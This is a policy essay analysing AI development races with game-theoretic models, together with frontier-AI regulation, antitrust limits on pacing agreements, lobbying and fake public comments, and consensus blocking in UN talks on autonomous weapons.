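The gap comes from what each company counts when deciding whether to take one more month. Suppose the total danger falls by *V* if all three companies take that month. If only one takes it, the danger falls by a third of *V*. That company loses 0.25 per cent of its expected earnings because the money arrives later, and about 2.5 per cent more because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The month is worth taking only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75 per cent, so *V* must be at least about 8.3 per cent.

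Under a common rule, nobody falls behind. The companies get the whole of *V* and lose only the 0.25 per cent. They will therefore accept a month's delay that reduces the danger by as little as a thirty-third of what a racing company would demand. In general, with *N* companies, a discount rate *r*, a contest that rewards each month's lead by *κ*, and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the industry's value, a racing company delays only if

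*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

while the common rule requires only that *V* ≥ *r*.

This is why a promise by one company achieves little. If one company slows all the way to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, about 27 per cent of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound everyone. A smaller cut does no better. If one company cuts its research to 10 per cent, the risk falls to 68 per cent, whereas a rule holding all three to 10 per cent would lower it to 52 per cent. A joint voluntary pledge would not hold either, because at the slow pace each company would gain by speeding up again.

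More or better safety research reduces the risk less than one might hope. In the baseline, 5 per cent of computing power goes to safety and the risk is 75 per cent. If every company had to spend 25 per cent on safety, the racers would put all the rest into capability research, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall only to 54 per cent. If safety research instead became 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but it falls only to 66 because the companies speed up. About a quarter of the gain is lost this way. At this pace, a month of waiting removes less danger, so companies are less willing to wait. The risk still falls overall, so this is a reason to combine safety work with a speed limit rather than to abandon it.

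### What the model assumes

The 75 per cent risk at full speed is an input to the model that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. If that risk is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, so the improvement shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. Gan also notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. The model cannot reproduce a race at the assumed speed if the risk is below about 12 per cent.

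Gan also assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then works out how strongly the prize must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore cannot show that companies are racing for a prize, but it usefully shows how much would be lost if they were. The gap also depends on a common rule under which research gets only 0.06 per cent of computing power, which is close to a halt. Companies with investors to repay seem very unlikely to agree to that. The version with a 12-month limit seems closer to what negotiators might achieve.

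In the model, companies would also slow to the pace of the common rule, even without a speed limit, if they all published their findings on capabilities immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would add to the danger of one shared frontier. Real companies publish late and withhold much of what they find. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see whatever is published.

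Each company in the model chooses one research share and never reacts to the others, which rules out the reciprocity Axelrod relied on. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can watch each other and change speed at any time, and the results are more hopeful.

### Hidden models and embedded evaluators

In one model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and each of two companies can race or keep pace with it. If the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is high, keeping pace is an equilibrium but racing forever is not. At intermediate levels, the companies may both race or both keep pace, as in a Stag Hunt. One company cannot bring about the better result just by slowing down, because its rival may keep racing.

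In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that care only about profit can restrain themselves without a regulator if they think the danger to their profits is large enough and can see what the other is doing. The second condition is hard to meet because a company's best model is often one it has not released. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival does not know about it. A company that secretly speeds up then keeps a lead even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

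To illustrate the effect using the formulas, suppose that at full speed a company's own progress raises its profits by 100 per cent a year, while a rival's progress lowers them by 80 per cent a year. Suppose also that companies discount future profits at 30 per cent a year and that safety advances at half of full speed.

| Yearly rate of disaster once AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can hold |
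|---|---|
| **Below 10%** | Pacing fails at any lag |
| **15%** | 7 months |
| **20%** | 14 months |
| **30%** | 30 months |
| **50% or more** | Pacing can hold at any lag |

With a lag of 14 months, a company that cheated would gain seven months' worth of full-speed progress before anyone noticed. Embedded evaluators would shorten the lag, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, as one that could do this. This gives the September pledges a purpose beyond public relations, and also a way to judge them. An evaluator who can report only to the company's own board doesn't help a rival decide whether it is safe to hold back. At the least, the evaluator would have to be free to tell the other companies that the company had exceeded the agreed pace, even if every technical detail stayed secret.

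Evaluators can do little if companies believe the danger is low, because pacing then fails even with full transparency. The two companies in the model care only about their own profits. If they gave some weight to the harm a disaster would do to other people, pacing would be easier to sustain.

Safety research speeds up the race in Gan's model but makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's, mostly because careful companies behave differently in the two models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, careful companies keep pace with safety, so they can move faster when safety does and they give up less by not racing. No company in Gan's model ties its speed to safety in this way. An agreement that linked development to demonstrated progress on safety might therefore make safety research more valuable, though someone would have to measure that progress.

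### Laws that turn promises into duties

Under binding rules, a careful company does not have to act alone, at least among the companies the rules cover. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice that many of them helped to draft. Meta refused to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law applies to both. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how it will use them.

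California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. New York's law, which starts in January 2027, has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

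California requires a company to follow its own framework, which turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The state does not specify how safe the company's models must be. Stelling and colleagues note that legislation increasingly relies on the frameworks in this way. This reliance makes the vagueness they found a legal problem as well, and it gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, the company can relax them and still obey the law.

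In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as its first model with "high" cyber capability. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra protection against misbehaviour by such a model, and that OpenAI broke California's law by not providing it. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguously worded and required the extra protection only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, which it did not think this one could.

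None of these laws limits the speed of development either. They might slow a company that had to delay a model to meet its own thresholds, but a company that met them could develop models as fast as it liked.

### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Competition law is one reason AI companies do not sign a contract to slow down together, even if they want to. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the leading AI companies to delay better products could look very much like one. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the ground that such bidding led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that competitors could not defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

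An agreement between car makers is an awkward precedent for an AI pause. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had been meeting to discuss technical standards. An AI pause would differ in holding back a technology that might harm the public, rather than one that would have protected it. But regulators still have good reason to be wary when rivals meet in private to decide how quickly to innovate.

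Agreements on safety standards are easier to defend. Gan explains that American officials judge many joint research and standard-setting projects by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his results support treating safety standards and limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but he does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Even the Accord's regular meetings may raise concerns, although its commitments do not cover the pace of research.

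Competition policy can also affect the race by changing the number of companies in it. In Gan's baseline, two companies put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and face a 53 per cent risk, while four put in 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that with enough competitors, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. In some versions of its model, mergers and ways for companies to bind themselves can improve welfare. But a merger would leave even fewer people in charge of a very powerful technology, and would be hard to undo if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected.

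A law that set the same pace for every developer would largely avoid the antitrust problem because it would require no private agreement. Congress could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on pacing, with officials present at the talks and the terms made public. This may be partly why "Pacing the Frontier", a petition by employees, is addressed to Washington and not to their own employers.

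## Whether consultation and consensus work without good faith

Officials writing a law on the pace of AI would need to know how dangerous the systems are, and the people who know most about that work for the companies the law would bind. Consultation is meant to draw out what they know, and consensus is meant to produce rules that everyone will keep. Both depend on some good faith. Participants have to report what they know and argue for what they believe, and when decisions require consensus, they also must not block a text merely to gain time or extract a favour. But a company can withhold a worrying test result, a lobby group can invent supporters, and a government can quarrel over an agenda, often without breaking any rule.

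### What a biased adviser can convey

In a 1982 article, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel asked how much an adviser will reveal when its aims differ from those of the person it advises and nobody can check its answer. Suppose a company knows its system's risk on a scale from 0 to 1, while the regulator thinks every value is equally likely. The regulator matches its safeguards to its estimate of the risk. The company wants cheaper safeguards, so it would like that estimate to be 0.05 below the true value. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the estimate and the value it prefers.

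Exact risk figures are useless when a company wants the regulator to slightly underestimate its risk. If the regulator believed the figures, a company with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. A regulator that expected this would add 0.05 to every report, so the company would report 0.50, and so on until the figures meant nothing. But the company can still honestly report a coarse grade.

| Grade reported | True risk | Regulator's estimate |
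|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **Medium** | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| **High** | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

If the true risk is 0.60, the company wants the regulator to estimate it at 0.55. Reporting "medium" produces an estimate 0.15 higher than the company wants, but reporting "low" produces one 0.28 lower, so the company truthfully reports "medium". "High" is the most precise grade because a company has little reason to claim it falsely, while "low" covers more than half the scale.

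With a gap of 1/20, the company can report at most three grades, which remove about 81 per cent of the regulator's uncertainty, measured by variance. A gap of 1/100 allows up to seven grades, and a gap of 1/10 only two. At 1/4 or more, the company can convey nothing, so the regulator gains nothing by asking. Even when the gap is small, a regulator that ignores every report gives the company no reason to make careful ones.

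The model fits AI fairly well because, as Chatham House points out, regulators mostly lack the computing power to test frontier models themselves and rely on what developers report. But the model leaves out penalties for lying and the chance that an auditor or employee will expose a false report, both of which would make honesty more attractive.

Several biased advisers can reveal much more than one. Marco Battaglini showed this in 2002 for decisions that involve more than one question. Suppose the regulator needs estimates of accident risk and privacy harm, and a developer and a privacy group both know the truth about each. The developer wants the accident figure to be 0.3 too low, and the privacy group wants the privacy figure to be 0.3 too high, but neither has a reason to distort the other figure. A bias of 0.3 would make each adviser useless on the figure it wants to distort, so the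 regulator can ask the developer about privacy and the privacy group about accidents, and get the truth on both.

Battaglini's result also holds when each adviser is biased on both questions, as long as the two biases point in different directions. Consulting two developers that both want lighter safeguards is little better than consulting one. The advisers must also know the facts and not collude, and the result is much weaker when the decision lies on a single scale.

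Voting creates its own reasons to mislead. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that, with three or more possible winners, any voting rule that does not rely on chance or always follow one voter's choice will sometimes let a voter get a better result by misstating its preferences. Suppose five states must choose a strong, moderate or weak treaty. Two prefer the weak one, two the moderate one and one the strong one, and a tie goes to the weaker text. If everyone votes honestly, the weak treaty wins. If the state that wants a strong treaty votes for the moderate one instead, the moderate treaty wins by three votes to two. The theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but voters may not always find them, and the result is not necessarily worse, since three of the five states here prefer the moderate treaty to the weak one.

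When states must agree on a single number, choosing the median of their proposals can remove the incentive to exaggerate. Suppose five states want companies to report serious incidents within 1, 3, 7, 14 and 30 days. If the rule uses the average, which is 11 days, the state that wants 30 can claim to want 300 and raise the deadline to 65. If the rule uses the median, the deadline stays at 7 days however much that state exaggerates. This works as long as each state prefers deadlines closer to its own ideal, though a state that dislikes the result may still refuse to join.

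### Invented supporters

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic. It received more than 22 million. New York's Attorney General reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced more than 8.5 million comments under real people's names, mostly without their consent. The Attorney General found no evidence that the companies knew about the fraud, although they had ignored warning signs. A 19-year-old student used software and invented names to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules.

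The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. The commission's majority already wanted repeal and voted for it, three to two, in December 2017. American agencies are supposed to respond to the arguments and evidence in comments, not count them, so the commission did not have to follow public opinion. Ryan Singel of Stanford later examined about 800,000 comments that did not come from form letters and found that 99.7 per cent opposed repeal. The public's real view could therefore be found, but someone had to look for it.

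Investigators could spot many of the 2017 comments because they repeated the same phrases. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 different comments on an Idaho health-care proposal. The government website accepted them, and they made up more than half of the comments it received. People did no better than chance when Weiss asked them to tell the generated comments from human ones. He then told the officials, who removed the generated comments.

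A more recent case involved a real decision. In June 2025 Southern California's air-quality board voted seven to five against rules to phase out gas-powered heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered campaigning. When officials contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they had not written to the board. That sample is much too small to show how many comments were fake. Using AI also isn't dishonest in itself, since a resident who reads a drafted letter and agrees with it is giving her own opinion. But members of a divided board could easily have mistaken an organised campaign for spontaneous opposition.

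### Who met the drafters of the EU Code

Participants in the European Union's consultation on its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI were mostly who they claimed to be, but they did not have equal access to the drafters. Work began in September 2024, with 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. They published drafts in November, December and March, and the final text in July 2025, more than two months late.

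Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large developers had privileged access. The developers attended separate workshops with the chairs, while civil-society groups were mostly limited to written comments and big online meetings. The Commission said it held separate workshops because developers would be the ones following the Code, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants.

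That explanation is reasonable, because drafters who do not understand how developers test their models will write bad rules. Battaglini's result suggests the arrangement was flawed because the developers, who had the information, all had reason to favour lighter duties, while the groups with different biases had little access to the facts. More workshops with more developers would not have helped much. Letting independent specialists examine the developers' evidence and question them about it might have helped.

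The text also changed in ways that developers wanted. Early drafts required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of risks they might consider. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process that month because it thought the draft neglected the right to reliable information. Under the final text, these developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider whether other risks apply, including risks to fundamental rights.

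The change is weak evidence of capture, because the drafters could have made it for legal reasons. The AI Act ties these duties to dangers specific to the most capable models, and discrimination is common in much simpler systems. But lobbying may still explain the change. Chatham House cites reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

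Twenty-six companies signed the whole Code at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. No Chinese developer signed. Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta is one of the largest developers, and it would probably have signed if the process had simply given developers what they wanted. Companies also had a practical reason to sign, since the Code made it easier to show compliance with the Act.

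### How one state can stop a consensus body

A UN conference that works by consensus adopts a text if no member formally objects, so every member has a veto. Suppose each of 128 states independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal. The proposal would pass about 28 per cent of the time, even though nearly every state supported it.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, has 128 parties and operates by consensus. The parties have discussed lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than a decade. At their 2021 review conference they could agree only to keep talking, which the American representative called "a dream mandate" because it ruled nothing out, according to Fortune (2021). In 2023 they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an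 instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature", according to a UN (2025) document, so even if the experts agreed, they would not settle whether the rules were binding.

A state can delay a proposal by disputing procedure, without attacking the proposal itself. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless outside groups spoke only once each, after governments had finished their discussion. Russia argued that the existing rule was vague and that observers had made political statements. The United States and at least ten other states rejected the demand. The dispute took up most of the first of three days, and the parties had to hold the whole meeting informally. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports that the annual meeting a year later lasted 31 minutes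 and skipped the general debate.

The experts finished their work despite this. According to a UN transcript, their chair reported that they had adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to treaty negotiations, including 70 parties to the Convention, a majority of its parties.

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia again objected to the role of observers. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that this stopped the parties from adopting an agenda. International Business Times UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, citing a German news agency, reports that no other state supported the demand. Delegates spent much of the week behind closed doors and continued past the Friday deadline.

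On 21 November, countries agreed to extend UN talks on autonomous weapons for two more years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of governmental experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Seven countries had proposed launching negotiations on firm rules, but not all the others agreed, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Arguments over procedure also kept the conference from reviewing how well states had followed the existing convention.

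This was more a compromise than a complete failure. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding text, while campaigners wanted a binding one within a year. The states now have a mandate to write an instrument, which they lacked before, and a shorter timetable than the United States proposed. But any of them can still block the result in 2028, and armed forces can keep deploying more autonomous weapons until then.

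Accounts conflict over who was responsible. Head Topics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* reports that one diplomat told AFP only a single delegation was actively opposing negotiations, while Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said "nobody's innocent". Under consensus, a state that wants a proposal to fail can stay quiet if another state will object. Reports also differ on what France and Germany wanted. International Business Times UK, citing NPR, lists both among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*, citing the Guardian, lists them among states that wanted only a political document.

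Russia says existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. It may sincerely believe this, and a state that argues for its view and then withholds consent is using consensus as intended. The repeated disputes over observers are better evidence of bad faith, because they delayed the talks whether or not Russia was right about the law.

### Votes without vetoes

Campaigners have used the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, to show how much support new rules have. Votes in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, go to the full Assembly for confirmation.

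| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Autonomous weapons, committee, November 2023** | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
| **Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025** | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| **Military AI, Assembly, December 2025** | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| **AI in nuclear command, Assembly, December 2025** | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against |
| **Members of the UN's AI panel, Assembly, February 2026** | 117 | 2 | 2 | Against |
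| **Autonomous weapons, committee, October 2026** | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

These votes reveal positions that consensus can hide. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records Russia's complaint in 2023 that the resolution would undermine the Geneva talks. The United States voted for the resolution that year but had changed sides by 2025. China abstained in both 2023 and 2026.

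A vote can still be hard to interpret. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States among the opponents of the resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, although it had agreed with China a year earlier that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The resolution also referred to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which may have put off the nuclear powers. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects do not bind states, so a government can vote for one without giving up any weapons.

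The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, without a vote. The following February, the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's 40 members. An American diplomat called the panel "a significant overreach" and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate, according to Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The United States had nevertheless let the founding text pass, so a state's failure to object appears to be poor evidence of its support.

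The panel could help with the problem Crawford and Sobel described, because its members come from many countries and kinds of organisation and are less likely to share one bias. But if companies keep their most important results secret, even a varied panel will not know them. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, warned that clear evidence about AI may arrive too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

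The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva that month after more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A summary that merged all the answers would have hidden this difference. The difference also suggests that many poorer countries see AI governance mainly as a question of access, so a treaty that only restricts AI development would offer them little.

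*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, as saying that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". The Dialogue avoids this problem because it doesn't negotiate binding rules, so states have little to block. That month the UN launched a separate commission on AI, whose members included executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but nobody from civil society. This drew a complaint similar to one made by critics of the EU Code.

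### The duty to negotiate

Some treaties make good faith in negotiation a legal duty. The best-known example is Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covers disarmament talks. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice found unanimously that states must bring these talks to a conclusion, not merely hold them.

A duty to negotiate is difficult to enforce because states can honestly fail to agree. In the Lake Lanoux case of 1957, a dispute between France and Spain over water, the arbitrators said a state could breach such a duty, for example, by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delay, ignoring agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. A state can avoid doing any of these things and still make only offers it knows its rival will reject.

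In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament in good faith by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. The cases could proceed only against Britain, India and Pakistan, which had accepted the Court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three because they found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. In the British case they split eight to eight, and the Court's president cast the deciding vote. The Court never ruled on whether Britain had negotiated in good faith.

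Political pressure has not achieved much more. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus. In October, 150 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution calling on the nuclear powers to meet their duty to negotiate, according to *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). China and Russia were among the seven states that voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

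An AI treaty could replace a general promise of good faith with duties that others can observe. It might require each party to answer proposals in writing within 60 days, give reasons for any refusal, and attend technical talks even during a political dispute. This would make stalling more visible, and perhaps more embarrassing, though a determined government could still fulfill these duties while refusing every proposal.

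### What the remedies give up

Identity checks are the cheapest defence against invented supporters, and a random sample can be enough. Officials could have quickly exposed the problem with the 2017 net-neutrality comments by picking ten at random and asking each supposed sender to confirm the comment. The chance that all ten were genuine was less than one in ten million. Checking everyone is less attractive because it may deter immigrants, whistleblowers and people who fear their employers. Identity checks also don't stop a company from paying real people to send its arguments.

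Disclosure of funding and meetings would have shown that broadband companies were behind an apparently popular campaign. But the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model already knows exactly how biased the company is and still cannot recover the detail the company leaves out. Disclosure therefore helps mainly when officials misjudge who they are hearing from. Companies may also be less candid if rivals will read the minutes, so some technical evidence may have to stay confidential, which would make the process less open.

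Opposed experts can supply some of the missing detail if both sides see the same evidence. For frontier AI, this would mean letting an outside critic inspect test results that only the developer now holds. Security concerns would limit the number of critics, and whoever chose them could exclude those most likely to cause trouble. The public would also have to trust the outcome of a dispute it could not fully follow.

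Randomly selected citizens' panels are difficult to pack with supporters because nobody can volunteer for a place. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and the next year about two-thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. France's climate convention of 150 citizens had less influence, because Emmanuel Macron rejected some of its proposals and weakened others after promising to pass them on unfiltered. Citizens also depend on the experts who brief them, so biased advice can still affect the decision. Random selection means that not everyone interested can take part, and unelected members may lack the authority to impose a costly rule. These panels are better suited to questions about acceptable risk than to negotiations between the United States and China.

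The autonomous-weapons convention partly allows majority voting, which prevents one state from blocking all the others. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out that under Article 8, a majority of the parties, at least 65, can have a negotiating conference convened without consensus. The 70 states counted by Human Rights Watch would have been enough if all of them had been willing to use Article 8. But the conference would have to adopt a new protocol the same way states adopted the original convention, which may let a single state veto the protocol.

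States outvoted on a treaty can also decline to join it. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Equal votes raise a question of legitimacy too, because a majority of the Assembly's members can represent a minority of the world's people and very few of its AI developers.

Smaller groups of willing states can act sooner and demand more. When the parties to the same weapons convention agreed only on limited restrictions on landmines in 1996, Canada invited governments to negotiate a full ban outside it. They signed the treaty in December 1997, and more than 160 states eventually joined. The ban changed the conduct of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave because they feared Russia.

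A group without the United States and China would leave out most of the frontier AI development it wanted to restrain. It could still set conditions for entry to its own markets, as the European Union does with American companies. Chatham House notes that governments elsewhere have so far not copied the EU's AI rules the way they copied some of its earlier ones. Market rules also have much less influence over a model that a foreign developer keeps for its own use.
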